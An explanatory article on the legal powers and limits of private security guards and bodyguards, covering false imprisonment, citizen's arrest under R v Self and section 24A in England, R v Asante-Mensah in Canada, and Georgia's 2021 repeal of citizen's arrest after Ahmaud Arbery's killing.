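# Legal limits on private security guards and bodyguards acting for clients

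## What private guards are, and where their authority comes from

A private security guard protects people, premises or goods for a client, the person or firm that pays for the protection. A bodyguard protects one particular person, work that the trade calls close protection. Either may have to stop a stranger, look in a bag, put someone out of a building or fight off an attack. Police officers do these things too, but they have public powers, which the law gives to officials and not to people in general. In most legal systems, guards have no such powers. What a guard may do to a stranger depends on rules that judges and legislators mostly wrote for ordinary citizens, landowners, shopkeepers and employers.

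No single body of American law sets out a private guard's powers, according to *Scope of Legal Authority of Private Security Personnel* (1976), a report by the Private Security Advisory Council, a panel of security executives, police and lawyers that advised the US Department of Justice. The limits come from constitutional, criminal, tort and contract law, as well as licensing rules. Many of the state statutes the panel surveyed have since changed, but its outline is still useful. Much of it also applies in England and other common-law countries, where judges have developed a large part of the law case by case.

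### Who does the work

Most guarding is routine work, such as watching shops for thieves, sitting at reception desks, patrolling warehouses and housing estates, and carrying cash. Door staff decide who gets into a pub or club. Rowe's *Active SIA licences top 500,000* gives British figures for February 2025 from the Security Industry Authority, the UK regulator. Of 501,232 active licences, 354,580 were for door supervision, 58,348 for guarding under contract and only 12,046 for close protection, or bodyguarding. The door figure overstates the number of people who work on doors, because a door licence also allows other guarding, while a guarding licence does not cover door work.

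In the United States, security guards outnumber police patrol officers by nearly two to one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) put the number of security guards in May 2025 at 1,283,470, against 670,520 police and sheriff's patrol officers. Including detectives and police supervisors, whom the Bureau counts separately, lowers the ratio to about 1.4 to one. The survey excludes the self-employed and anyone who works for a private household, so it does not count a bodyguard on a family's own payroll.

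Ratios of guards to police depend heavily on who counts as a guard. In *Size matters*, Pazzona and White (2024) found 2.4 licensed guards for every UK police officer in September 2021, but only 1.17 when they used a survey of people employed in the industry. Their most likely explanation is that many licence holders work in security only occasionally or not at all. Global figures are rougher and older. The Small Arms Survey (2011) estimated from a review of 70 countries that formal private security employed between 19.5 and 25.5 million people worldwide.

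### The state monopoly on force

A private workforce of that size seems to fit badly with a familiar idea of the state, best known from the sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. He argued that a state must be defined by its means rather than its aims, since states have pursued almost every aim there is.

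Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force, but he added that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force "only to the extent to which the state permits it". The monopoly is therefore compatible with a great deal of private force, provided the state decides who may use it and when. A guard who holds a thief because a statute allows it is acting within the monopoly, but he goes outside it if he then beats the thief as a punishment.

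Weber was describing how modern states work, and his claim about where the right to use force comes from can be disputed. Someone who thinks self-defence is a natural right will say that the state recognises it rather than grants it. The dispute makes little difference to a guard in court, since the judge will apply the local rule either way.

### Crime, tort and false imprisonment

Courts enforce the limits on guards through criminal law and tort law. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes, and a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person sues, usually for money. One act can be both. A guard who grabs a customer for no lawful reason may face a criminal charge of assault and a lawsuit for battery, the tort of unlawful touching. The Private Security Advisory Council thought that criminal law set only the outer limits on a guard's conduct, because prosecutors must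 prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually intent as well. Tort law covers more of a guard's daily work, but it restrains guards only through the threat of a later lawsuit, so they often have to judge on the spot whether an act is lawful.

The tort that matters most for guards is false imprisonment, which means holding someone without legal authority. In some places it is also a crime. It does not require a locked room or physical contact. In *Riley v. Stone*, a North Carolina case, the court held that words alone can be enough if they compel a person to stay where he does not wish to be. Deception can also be enough, as in the Illinois case *Winans v. Congress Hotel* (1922), where a security officer falsely said he had a warrant for a person's arrest. Someone who freely agrees to stay is not imprisoned, as a New Mexico court held in *Martinez v. Sears, Roebuck* (1970), though the Council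 added that what counts as consent is debatable. A customer may not feel free to refuse a request from someone in uniform.

Reasonable force is force that is necessary for a lawful purpose and in proportion to it. A guard who has the right to remove a drunk from a bar loses the law's protection if he breaks the man's jaw to do it. If the guard had no right to hold someone, even a light grip on the arm is unlawful because it served no lawful purpose.

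### Five sources of authority

A guard's authority over strangers can come from rights everyone has, the client's property rights, a contract, a licence or, rarely, a grant of public powers. These sources allow very different things, and much of the trouble guards get into comes from confusing them.

Under common law, anyone may use reasonable force to defend themselves or another person, and being paid to do so doesn't change that right. Courts therefore judge a bodyguard who shoves an attacker away from a client much as they would judge a passer-by who did the same. Deadly force, meaning force likely to cause death or serious injury, generally requires a comparable threat. Where local law allows it, anyone may also make a citizen's arrest, which is an arrest by someone who is not an official. By the Council's count, 45 US states allowed this in 1976, on terms that varied widely. A guard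 may make such an arrest to hand the suspect to the authorities, but not to extract a confession.

A guard can use these rights only in response to an attack or a crime. They do not allow a guard to stop people on a hunch, demand names or carry out a warrant.

A guard's routine authority comes from **the client's property rights**. Whoever lawfully occupies a building may generally decide who comes in, set conditions for entry and withdraw permission later. At common law, a visitor who refuses to leave after the occupier withdraws permission becomes a trespasser, and the occupier may use reasonable force to remove him, normally after asking him to go and giving him time to leave. A guard does all this on the occupier's behalf. The Council reasoned that when an owner puts a guard in lawful possession of property, the guard also gains the owner's privilege of defending it.

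The authority stops at the boundary of the property. A guard in a shopping centre can order a disruptive person to leave, but a bodyguard walking beside a client on a public pavement has only the rights that everyone has and cannot order anyone to leave.

Searches by consent rest on the occupier's power to set conditions of entry. An occupier who may refuse entry can usually allow it on conditions, such as a bag search. In the United States, the constitutional limits on searches do not ordinarily apply to private guards. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence did not apply to searches by private parties. But a guard who goes through a bag without permission can still be sued for trespass or battery. The Council found little common law on private searches and identified four grounds that seemed safe: the person's actual consent,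 consent implied by the terms of a job, a valid arrest and a valid detention.

Some of a guard's powers to search were uncertain. A New York court in *People v. Santiago* (1967) accepted a store guard's search of a shoplifter as part of an arrest, while Ohio's statute at the time prohibited searches during shoplifting detentions. The Council thought the law was unclear for visitors and customers who had not been arrested, and saw no authority to detain and search them without consent.

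**Contract.** The agreement between a client and a security firm sets out the guard's duties, often more narrowly than the law requires. For instance, a client can tell guards never to chase anyone, even where the law would let them. The agreement also settles who carries the insurance and who bears the cost if a third party gets hurt. It cannot give a guard a right that the client lacks. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American restaurants from turning diners away because of their race, so a guard hired by a restaurant may not do so either. The agreement also does not bind third parties.

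Employees, by contrast, have a contract with their employer, and American labour arbitrators have had to decide how far it lets guards search them. A 1962 ruling about Friedrich Refrigerators held that a worker's refusal to let a guard inspect his briefcase was grounds for dismissal, but it did not entitle the guard to force the case open. In 1965 another ruling went against a company that wanted an employee to empty his pockets.

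In many places guards need a licence to work for pay. The licence usually gives them no extra power over strangers, though it may make them look like minor officials. Pazzona and White note that Britain's licensing system covers contract guards but not guards whom a business employs directly, except for door supervisors. Two guards in neighbouring shops may therefore do the same work and have the same right to arrest a thief, even though only one has a licence.

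In *Weyandt v. Mason's Stores* (1968), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the state's Private Detective Act did not deputise a store detective licensed under it, and that he had only the authority of a private citizen. Some licences add a permission, such as leave to carry a gun, but authorities can also suspend or revoke them, so a licence is at least as much a restraint on the guard as a benefit.

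Some legislatures and cities give guards part of a police officer's authority by deputising them or appointing them as special police, usually for a limited area. Licences usually add no power, but in St Louis in 1976 the licence itself carried police powers within an assigned district. Guards given such powers can also become subject to limits that otherwise bind only officials. American lawyers call this the problem of state action, meaning conduct that counts as the government's and so falls under the Constitution. In a 1975 survey of the American Society for Industrial Security that the Council cited, 74% of respondents said that private security staff should not, in general, have the same legal authority as the police.

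### A bag at the door

Suppose a guard with no public powers asks a visitor to open her rucksack as she enters an office building in an American state or in England. The guard may ask, as anyone may. If she agrees, her consent makes the search lawful, but only as far as she has consented, so agreeing to open her bag does not allow him to reach into her coat. If she refuses, he may not open the bag himself, but he may refuse to let her past the desk because the occupier has made the search a condition of entry.

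If she is already inside, the guard can tell her to leave. If she refuses that too, he can use reasonable force to walk her out. His authority to do this comes from the occupier, and the building's owner would have the same authority in his place.

Suppose a guard in an office lobby stands in front of the exit and tells a woman who has refused to open her rucksack to stay until a manager comes down. His right to remove her from the building does not let him keep her there. To detain her, he needs grounds for a citizen's arrest or a special rule such as the shopkeeper's privilege. That privilege lets shops hold a suspected thief briefly and reasonably, and would not normally apply in an office lobby. Refusing to open a bag is not in itself a crime, so unless he has other grounds, such as having seen her put a stolen laptop in the rucksack, he is probably committing false imprisonment, even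 if he never touches her.

The visitor can sue the guard, but he may have little money, so she will probably also sue the firm that employs him. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A firm can also be at fault itself, for example if it gives an untrained guard a gun and sends him out to work. If the guard's employer is a contractor, the client that occupies the building may point to a clause making the contractor responsible, but the Council noted that American courts had sometimes held a party liable to an injured outsider despite such a clause. The Council also reported that employers were usually not liable for the acts of special police, so a guard's public powers could affect whom the visitor was able to sue.

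## When a guard may arrest: R v Self in England and R v Asante-Mensah in Canada

To hold a suspected criminal until the police arrive, a guard in England or Canada usually has to rely on the power of citizen's arrest. The hard cases are those in which the guard had good reason to suspect someone but was wrong. If the arrest was unlawful, the guard has committed false imprisonment, and the person held was entitled to use reasonable force to escape. English law is strict about such mistakes, and the leading case is R v Self, which involved the suspected theft of a bar of chocolate.

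### A bar of chocolate in Kingston

On 29 October 1990 Mrs Stanton, a store detective at Woolworths in Kingston, watched Graham Self pick up a chocolate bar worth 79 pence. A moment later he was handling Christmas cards with both hands and the chocolate had disappeared. He left without paying. Self was a detective constable with some 17 years' service, but this did not affect the outcome of the case.

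Stanton and a young sales assistant, Stuart Frost, followed Self into the street, where she saw him take the bar out of his pocket and throw it under a car. She told him she did not want to call the police over a bar of chocolate and that he should come back to the store. When Frost accused him of shoplifting, Self scratched, punched and kicked Frost, then ran. A passing motorist, Jonathon Mole, joined the chase, caught Self by the wrist and told him he was making a citizen's arrest. Self kicked Mole too before the two men held him.

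Self told the jury that he had forgotten the chocolate, found it in his pocket outside and panicked. The jury acquitted him of theft but convicted him, by majorities, of assaulting Frost and Mole with intent to resist lawful arrest. That offence requires a lawful arrest, and the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in *R. v Self* (1992) because neither man had power to arrest him.

Under the law at the time, any person could arrest someone he reasonably suspected of an arrestable offence (broadly, one serious enough to carry five years in prison) where that offence "has been committed". The court read those last words as a condition. Since the jury had acquitted Self, there had been no theft, and so no offence of which Frost and Mole could reasonably suspect him.

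A police officer did not have to meet that condition. He needed reasonable grounds to suspect that an offence had taken place and that the person he arrested had committed it, and he could be wrong about both. If an officer had arrested Self on the same evidence, the arrest would have been lawful and Self's kicks would have been crimes. The trial judge had in effect given the jury the rule for police officers by telling them that a citizen's arrest was public-spirited "whether right or wrong" if there was reasonable cause to suspect. Neither side's barrister considered the statute at the trial.

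The Court of Appeal cited an older case, *Walters v W H Smith & Son* (1914), in which an employee acquitted of stealing from the bookseller successfully sued it for false imprisonment. Under that case, a private person who makes an arrest must show that someone had actually committed the particular crime, and that he had reasonable cause to suspect the person he arrested. The judge in *Walters* relied on the seventeenth-century jurist Matthew Hale. Hale thought that an honest arrest of the wrong man should be lawful where there had been a real felony, because otherwise criminals would escape, but he saw no ground for suspicion where there had been no felony at all.

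### Section 24A

Parliament rewrote these powers in the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*. A new section 24 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* covers constables (police officers of any rank), and section 24A covers everyone else in England and Wales, including guards. Section 24A added new conditions but kept the requirement that an offence "has been committed" for arrests after the event, so the reasoning in *Self* still applies to those arrests.

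The first condition for an arrest under section 24A is that the offence is indictable, which means that the Crown Court, where juries sit, can try it. Indictable offences include the most serious crimes and the large group of "either way" offences, which magistrates can also try. Theft and burglary are indictable. Only magistrates can try common assault and being drunk and disorderly, so a guard who sees a customer slap a cashier cannot use section 24A. The guard may still defend the cashier, and at common law anyone may detain a person to stop a breach of the peace, which broadly means violence or an immediate threat of it. Section 24A also excludes the offences of stirring up hatred in the Public Order Act 1986.

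While an offence is going on, a guard may arrest the person committing it, or anyone he reasonably suspects of committing it. Once it is over, he may arrest the person who committed it, or anyone he reasonably suspects of having done so, but only if an offence was actually committed. He may not arrest someone for an offence he expects them to commit, though a constable may do so under section 24 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* as it stood in 2020.

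Even then, the guard needs reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary for one of the reasons in the Act. These are to stop the person injuring himself or anyone else, suffering injury, causing loss of or damage to property, or making off before a constable can take responsibility for him. They do not include punishing or questioning him.

Finally, it must appear to the guard that it is not reasonably practicable for a constable to make the arrest instead. This wording is less demanding than the necessity test, since it depends on how things appeared to the guard and does not expressly require reasonable grounds. But a guard who can see a police officer at the shop door will struggle to meet it.

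A guard making an arrest must tell the person as soon as practicable that he is under arrest and why, though a private arrester need not state what is obvious. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime* cites section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 as the source of the right to use reasonable force in making a lawful arrest. Whether a guard may ever use deadly force against a thief is a separate and much harder question.

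### A £30 item hidden in a bag

Suppose a shop guard in Leeds sees a man put a £30 bottle of perfume in his rucksack, walk past the tills and head for the exit. Theft is an indictable offence, and the guard has seen it committed. No officer is in sight, and if the man leaves, the shop will probably lose the perfume and he will be gone before one can arrive. The guard may arrest him, say that it is for theft, and hold his arm if he tries to push past. The Act gives only constables the power to search people after an arrest, so unless the man agrees to open his rucksack, the guard would do better to keep it in view and leave the search to the police.

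If the man agrees to wait in the manager's office, the guard has little reason to arrest him. An arrest is also harder to justify if he has handed the perfume back and the shop does not intend to call the police. Stanton's remark to Self would be a problem for a guard today, because a guard who does not mean to send for a constable cannot easily claim to be holding someone until one takes over.

Now suppose the guard is wrong. The man bought the perfume in another shop that morning, took it out to compare prices and put it back, so there has been no theft. If the guard arrests him in the street ten minutes later, the guard is in the same position as Frost and Mole. The arrest is unlawful even if the guard's suspicion is entirely reasonable, and the man can sue the guard and, very likely, the guard's employer.

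The law is less clear if the guard stops him at the door. For an offence still in progress, section 24A requires only reasonable grounds to suspect, and does not on its face require the offence to be real. A guard could argue that a shoplifter on his way out is still stealing. In *R v Atakpu* (1993), the Court of Appeal accepted that a theft can continue for as long as the thief can sensibly be regarded as in the act of stealing. Prosecutors made a similar argument in *Self*, suggesting that a thief running away was in substance still committing the offence. The judges declined to decide when a theft ends because, in their view, there had been no theft. How *Self* applies to a suspected offence in progress was still an open question in 2017, when it arose in the case described in QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Sowande v CPS* (2017).

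This gives guards an odd incentive to arrest early. Shops often prefer to wait until a suspect has passed the tills, because someone who walks out without paying is harder to mistake for a customer who means to pay. But the longer the guard waits, the more likely a court is to treat the theft as over, and then a reasonable mistake about whether there was a theft no longer protects him.

The guard could also arrest the wrong person. Suppose someone did steal the perfume, but the guard arrests another customer wearing a similar green coat. Because an offence has been committed, the arrest is lawful if he had reasonable grounds for suspecting her and the other conditions are met. She probably has no claim for false imprisonment, even though the experience is as bad for her as for the man in the street.

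### Thefts of £200 or less

Many people in Britain believe that the police cannot or will not act on shop thefts below £200. The belief stems from the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014*, which created the category "low-value shoplifting" for goods with a shop price of £200 or less. Only magistrates could try these cases unless an adult defendant chose the Crown Court. An offence that only magistrates can try is not normally indictable, so a guard might reasonably wonder whether he could still arrest anyone for low-value shoplifting.

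The guard in Leeds has the same power of arrest over the theft of a £30 bottle of perfume as over a £300 one, because the 2014 Act also provided that any reference to an indictable offence in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act includes low-value shoplifting. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, made a similar point about the underlying offence in the House of Lords in February 2026. She explained that shoplifting was, and still is, charged as theft, which is always an either-way offence (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

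Parliament has since voted to abolish the category through section 47 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which repeals the £200 rule and the clause that kept such thefts within the arrest power. Guards will still be able to arrest for these thefts, because a theft of any value will then be ordinary theft, which is indictable. The repeal does not apply to offences committed before it takes effect, which will happen only when ministers make regulations. The Home Office gave no date for this in a written answer of 13 July 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Retail Trade* (2026).

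The government's reasons for the repeal had little to do with powers of arrest. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government describes a "perceived immunity" for small thefts and accepts that the threshold never prevented the police from acting.

The same Act creates an offence of assaulting a retail worker, and its wide definition should cover a shop's guards. The offence will not widen their power to arrest, because only magistrates will try it, which puts it outside section 24A. If an attacker causes real injury, a guard could still arrest for a more serious, indictable assault. In November 2026 the chief executive of the British Retail Consortium, a trade body, was still urging ministers to bring the offence into force, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary launches intensive effort to tackle shop theft* (2026).

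### The taxi driver at Toronto airport

*Self* concerned whether a power to arrest existed at all. In Canada, *R v Asante-Mensah* settled how a private person may use such a power when the suspect will not cooperate.

Daniel Asante-Mensah drove a taxi in Toronto and had no permit to pick up passengers at Pearson International Airport. On 4 June 1990, the airport authorities served him with a notice banning him from the airport for any purpose, according to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Daniel Asante-Mensah v. Her Majesty The Queen*. He kept coming back, and in 1991 an airport inspector found him there, touched him on the shoulder and told him he was under arrest for trespass and would have to wait for the police. The inspector then stood between him and his taxi. Asante-Mensah pushed the car door into the inspector, forcing him back, and drove away.

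The inspector in R v Asante-Mensah, who was not a police officer, got his power to arrest from Ontario's Trespass to Property Act. The Act lets an occupier, or anyone the occupier authorises, arrest a person they reasonably believe to be trespassing. A shopping centre's guards may have the same authority. In England, trespass alone is generally not a crime, so a guard cannot arrest anyone for it.

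Like Self, Asante-Mensah faced a charge of assault with intent to resist arrest. He argued that the Ontario Act gave occupiers a power to arrest but did not mention force, and that legislators could not have meant private citizens to manhandle people over an offence punishable only by a fine. The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed, and on 11 July 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed his appeal.

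Justice Binnie based his judgment on the long-standing common law meaning of "arrest". An arrest involves taking control of a person, either by touching him in order to detain him or by words to which he submits. It carries the right to use reasonable force. If a power of arrest ended whenever the suspect chose to walk away, it would be little more than a power to ask him to stay. Legislators who use the word without redefining it adopt its ordinary legal meaning.

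The court also held that an arrest continues until the person can be handed to the police. The inspector had arrested Asante-Mensah with a touch and a few words before blocking the driver's way to the taxi. If the arrest had ended with those words, the inspector would have needed fresh authority to block him. Because it continued, he could use reasonable force to maintain custody as well as to begin it.

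Trespass is a minor offence, so it will justify little force, and escorting the trespasser to the exit will often make more sense.

The Ontario Act also treats mistakes differently from *Self*. In a later case, summarised in vLex's *Gentles v Com Housing*, the argument was that guards could not arrest a resident of a housing complex for trespass because the ban on trespassing did not apply to someone with a right to be there. The Ontario Court of Appeal answered that a different section gave the power of arrest, and it required only reasonable grounds to believe that the person was trespassing. An Ontario guard who is reasonably mistaken about a trespass therefore has protection that an English guard lacks when reasonably mistaken about a completed theft.

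That protection applies only on the property. In 2009 a man stole plants from David Chen's grocery shop in Toronto and came back about an hour later. Chen and his employees chased him, caught him, tied him up and put him in a van. The police charged Chen, and a court acquitted him in 2010. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that Chen could not rely on the trespass law, partly because he was off his property, and had to justify his actions under the national Criminal Code.

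Canada's Parliament amended section 494 of the Criminal Code in 2012. An owner, or someone the owner authorises, may arrest a person he finds committing an offence on or in relation to the property. He may now also make the arrest within a reasonable time afterwards if he reasonably believes that a police officer could not feasibly do so. Germany's rule on timing is narrower. Under section 127 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, anyone may detain a person caught in the act or pursued directly afterwards, if the suspect seems likely to flee or nobody can establish his identity at once. German lawyers disagree about whether an offence must actually have been committed. Civil judges of the Federal Court of Justice have accepted strong suspicion based on the visible circumstances, which protects the person making the arrest more than *Self* does.

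### Handing the person over

Under the Ontario trespass law, the arrester must promptly call an officer and hand the person over. Section 494 requires anyone who is not a peace officer to deliver the person to one "forthwith". The inspector could keep Asante-Mensah from his taxi because he was holding him for the police. The law the inspector relied on would not have let him hold Asante-Mensah in a back office until he promised to stay away.

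In England, the duty to hand over a suspect comes from common law and allows slightly more delay. In *John Lewis & Co v Tims* (1952), store detectives stopped a mother and daughter on suspicion of theft and took them to an office, where they waited while management decided whether to prosecute. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a private arrester must take a suspect to the police or a magistrate as soon as reasonably possible, but not necessarily immediately. It found that a short wait for the manager's decision was reasonable.

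The guard can meet this duty only if an officer comes. English police chiefs have promised to prioritise calls where store security has detained someone, according to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. If nobody arrives, the guard's position weakens the longer he waits, and at some point he has to let the suspect go.

### Who should bear the risk of a mistake

*Self* leaves the arrester liable for one kind of honest mistake. One argument for this is that a shopper who has done nothing wrong loses her liberty, often in front of her neighbours, to someone whose employer is paid to protect a shop's stock. The shop benefits from vigilant guards, and it or the security firm can insure against their mistakes and train them to make fewer, while the shopper can do neither. Police officers also make mistakes, but they are subject to misconduct proceedings and a public complaints system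 as well as the courts. If guards suspect some groups of customers more than others, a rule that excused every reasonable suspicion would leave those customers to bear most of the harm.

However, the guard may have done everything that could be asked of him. Theft requires dishonesty, and he cannot see whether the man with chocolate in his pocket is a thief or merely absent-minded. In *The perils of a citizen's arrest*, Parpworth (2024) argued for reform to give citizens, guards and store detectives better protection. He was writing after Chris Philp, then the policing minister, had suggested more citizen's arrests as an answer to shoplifting. Encouraging people to make arrests while leaving them exposed to liability if a jury later acquits the suspect is an uncomfortable policy. That risk probably deters some useful arrests, though it is hard to tell how many, because shops also discourage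 staff from tackling thieves for fear of injuries.

The risk is somewhat smaller than *Self* suggests. The judges treated the acquittal as proof that there had been no theft, but an acquittal may only mean that the prosecution did not prove theft beyond reasonable doubt. In August 1993 Birmingham magistrates acquitted a shopper, Mr Stanley, of stealing a pair of trousers. According to evidence in a later civil trial (judgment on BAILII), he was wearing a second pair under his own after he was stopped, with the ends tucked into his socks. A criminal acquittal does not decide a civil claim, so a guard sued by an acquitted shopper may still try to prove the theft on the balance of probabilities. A guard who is prosecuted can also rely more readily on an honest mistake. In *R v Faraj* (2007) the Court of Appeal accepted in principle that a householder could have a defence if he detained a man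 he genuinely but wrongly took for a burglar.

The weakest part of the English rule is that the lawfulness of the arrest decides both whether an innocent shopper gets compensation and whether someone may punch a shop assistant who had good reason to stop him. Parliament could separate these questions by keeping the firm liable for its guard's reasonable mistake while making it an offence to attack the guard for it. Innocent people would then have to submit to private guards much as they must already submit to the police, which is a lot to require when the guard is in plain clothes and has not explained himself. The change would be easier to defend if it covered only a short detention by an identifiable guard who had already called the police.

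## Georgia's repeal of citizen's arrest and the exception it kept for guards

Guards in England and Canada have largely the same power of arrest as other people, and the debate is about how wide that power should be. The US state of Georgia abolished its general power of citizen's arrest in 2021, after three men chased and killed a runner, Ahmaud Arbery, and defended the chase as a citizen's arrest. The same Act let businesses and licensed guards continue to detain people, so a guard in Georgia may now hold a stranger in situations where a passer-by may not.

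### The 1863 statute

Georgia's citizen's arrest law dated from 1863, during the Civil War. In 2020, it allowed a private person to arrest someone for an offence committed "in his presence or within his immediate knowledge". If the offence was a felony (broadly, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison) and the offender was escaping, "reasonable and probable grounds of suspicion" were enough.

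The first rule covered even minor offences, but it required something close to witnessing them. The statute did not define "immediate knowledge". A woman who hears her neighbour's window break and then sees a man climbing out probably has it, while someone who recognises a face from last month's security footage probably does not. The rule for escaping felons required less certainty, but its wording still required a felony and an escape.

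Licensed guards had their own section in Georgia's licensing law, which gave them roughly the same power as anyone else.

### The killing of Ahmaud Arbery

On 23 February 2020 Arbery, a 25-year-old Black man, went for a run through Satilla Shores, a neighbourhood near Brunswick. He stopped at a house under construction, which had no doors or keep-out signs, and then ran on. The federal appeals judge Branch (2025) described what followed in *United States of America versus William Bryan*. Gregory McMichael, a retired law enforcement officer, saw Arbery pass, recognised him from earlier footage of the site and suspected him of recent burglaries. McMichael and his son Travis took a revolver and a shotgun and went after Arbery in a pickup truck.

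A neighbour, William Bryan, saw the chase from his porch. He did not recognise Arbery or the McMichaels and did not know why they were chasing him, but his "instinct" was that Arbery had done something wrong, so he joined in with his own truck. The men cut Arbery off several times. When Arbery ran at Travis McMichael and grabbed for the shotgun, McMichael shot him dead.

Arbery had not committed a crime. Surveillance cameras had recorded him at the site before, but he had taken nothing. Branch noted that his visits were not even criminal trespass, because nobody had told him to leave or given him notice to stay out.

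The local district attorney stepped aside because Gregory McMichael had worked for her office, so George Barnhill, from a neighbouring district, was the first prosecutor to assess the evidence. In an April 2020 letter to the police, he quoted the citizen's arrest statute and advised against arresting anyone. He thought the men had "solid first hand probable cause" to pursue a burglary suspect and were entitled to hold him for the police. But probable cause was relevant only to an escaping felon, and nobody in either truck had seen Arbery commit a felony that day. Barnhill later withdrew over his own conflict of interest.

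More than two months passed without an arrest. Then Bryan's phone video of the shooting leaked, and state investigators took over from the local police, CBS News reported. Charges soon followed. By then, a weak reading of the statute had nearly ended the case, which helps explain why legislators later chose to repeal it rather than define it more clearly.

### The verdicts and the appeals

At the 2021 trial, the McMichaels' lawyers argued that the men were making a lawful citizen's arrest and that Travis McMichael had fired in self-defence. Judge Timothy Walmsley told the jury that a private person had to make an arrest immediately after the offence or, for a felony, during the escape. This instruction was very damaging to the defence because it meant that Travis McMichael's sighting of Arbery at the site twelve days earlier could not justify an arrest on 23 February.

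The jury convicted all three men of murder on 24 November 2021. It also convicted them of false imprisonment and attempted false imprisonment, according to WHYY's *Arbery killers get life in prison; no parole for father, son*. A lawful citizen's arrest would have been a defence to those two charges, so the jury in effect rejected that defence. False imprisonment was also one of the felonies on which the prosecution based its felony murder charges. Under Georgia's felony murder rule, a person who causes a death while committing a felony is guilty of murder even without intending to kill. The ACLU of Georgia's *McMichaels, Bryan guilty of murdering Ahmaud Arbery* records that Bryan, who shot nobody, was found guilty on three counts of felony murder.

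Walmsley sentenced the McMichaels to life without parole. Bryan also received life, but he can seek parole after 30 years, according to MPR News' *All 3 white men convicted of Ahmaud Arbery's murder are sentenced* (2022).

In October 2024 the three asked Walmsley for a new trial, arguing among other things that the jury was tainted and that one of them had ineffective counsel, according to GPB's *Georgia men who killed Ahmaud Arbery want a new trial*. Lawyers questioned one juror about a hot dog he had picked up at a rally for Arbery near the courthouse. *Judge in Ahmaud Arbery murder trial resigns to join Atlanta law firm* (Manins, 2026) reported that Walmsley has since left the bench, giving up his cases on 1 September 2026. Another judge will decide any part of the motions he had not decided by then.

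A federal jury convicted the men in 2022 of attempted kidnapping and of interfering with Arbery's rights because of his race. A divided appeals court upheld those convictions on 14 November 2025. In May 2026, Travis McMichael asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision, and the docket in *Travis McMichael, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) listed 11 September as the deadline for the government's response. Winning would not free him, because his state life sentence is separate.

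### What House Bill 479 abolished

Georgia's legislators passed the repeal before the Arbery trial. The Senate approved it by 52 votes to 1 on 29 March 2021, and the House agreed to the final text by 169 to 0 two days later, according to LegiScan's *GA HB479* (2021). Governor Brian Kemp, who had called the old wording "ripe for abuse", signed it on 10 May. It took effect at once but did not apply to proceedings already under way, so the old statute still governed the trial.

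The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 479* (2021) repealed the whole article on arrest by private persons, along with the separate section on guards' powers of arrest. The phrase "immediate knowledge" survives only for police officers. A new section, 17-4-80, lists the private persons who may still "detain" someone:

| Who may detain | On what grounds |
|---|---|
| Shops and their staff | Reasonable grounds to believe the person committed or attempted shoplifting, refund fraud or fraud with receipts or barcodes |
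| Restaurants and their staff | Reasonable grounds to believe the person committed or attempted theft, including theft of services |
| Other businesses and their staff, on their own property or where they are doing business | The same as for restaurants |
| Inspectors who weigh trucks for the state | When needed for their duties |
| Licensed or registered guards and private detectives | When needed in the performance of their business, if they conduct it in line with the licensing law |

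Among business owners, the bill first introduced in the Georgia General Assembly let only those running shops and restaurants detain people. Legislators extended this to other businesses before the bill passed. The Metro Atlanta Chamber welcomed the bill in its *Capitol Update* (2021), partly because companies could still detain people temporarily.

A detention is not an arrest under this scheme, but it can feel much the same to the person detained. The main difference is that the detainer must either release the person or contact the police within a reasonable time. If he does not release the person, he must hand them over to an officer, along with any belongings he took from them.

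The Act as passed sets no maximum period of detention and does not require the person's release if no officer arrives within a reasonable time, although some news reports said it did. A guard who calls the police promptly and then waits three hours has complied with the letter of that subsection, but a court might still find that detaining the person for that long was not "needed".

Under the Act, someone detaining a suspect may use reasonable force to the extent he reasonably believes it necessary. He may use force intended or likely to cause death or great bodily harm only to defend himself or another person, to defend a home, or to prevent a forcible felony, meaning one that involves violence or the threat of it. A guard therefore may not shoot a shoplifter to stop him leaving. If the shoplifter attacks the guard, the ordinary law of self-defence applies.

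### The shopkeeper's privilege

Part of this scheme was already familiar, since most American states have some form of shopkeeper's privilege. The privilege developed because shopkeepers who let a suspect leave would probably lose the goods, but those who stopped an innocent customer could be liable for false imprisonment. It protects shopkeepers who make a reasonable mistake, unlike the English rule in *R v Self* once a suspected theft is over.

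Georgia's protection for shops that detained suspected shoplifters long predated the repeal. Under Justia's *2006 Georgia Code* (2006), a customer suing for false arrest or false imprisonment could recover nothing if her behaviour would have led a reasonable person to think she was shoplifting and the manner and length of the detention were reasonable. Under Justia's *2014 Georgia Code* (2014), an anti-theft device that went off as someone left counted as reasonable cause to stop that person.

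If a customer sets off the alarm because a cashier forgot to remove a tag from a coat she has paid for, the guard may stop her and ask for the receipt. If she produces it and he still keeps her in a back room for an hour, he has probably lost the protection. The Georgia Court of Appeals considered a similar dispute in a 1996 case about a supermarket security employee, summarised in LexPlug's *Brown v. Super Discount Markets, Inc*. It assessed the decision to detain separately from the way the employee carried it out, and required both to be reasonable. Where the important facts are in dispute, a jury decides.

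The old privilege was mainly a defence to a lawsuit. House Bill 479 added an express power to detain and gave restaurants the same protection from lawsuits. That protection does not clearly cover a contract guard at an office block, who would have to show that section 17-4-80 authorised what he did.

### A power that depends on the job

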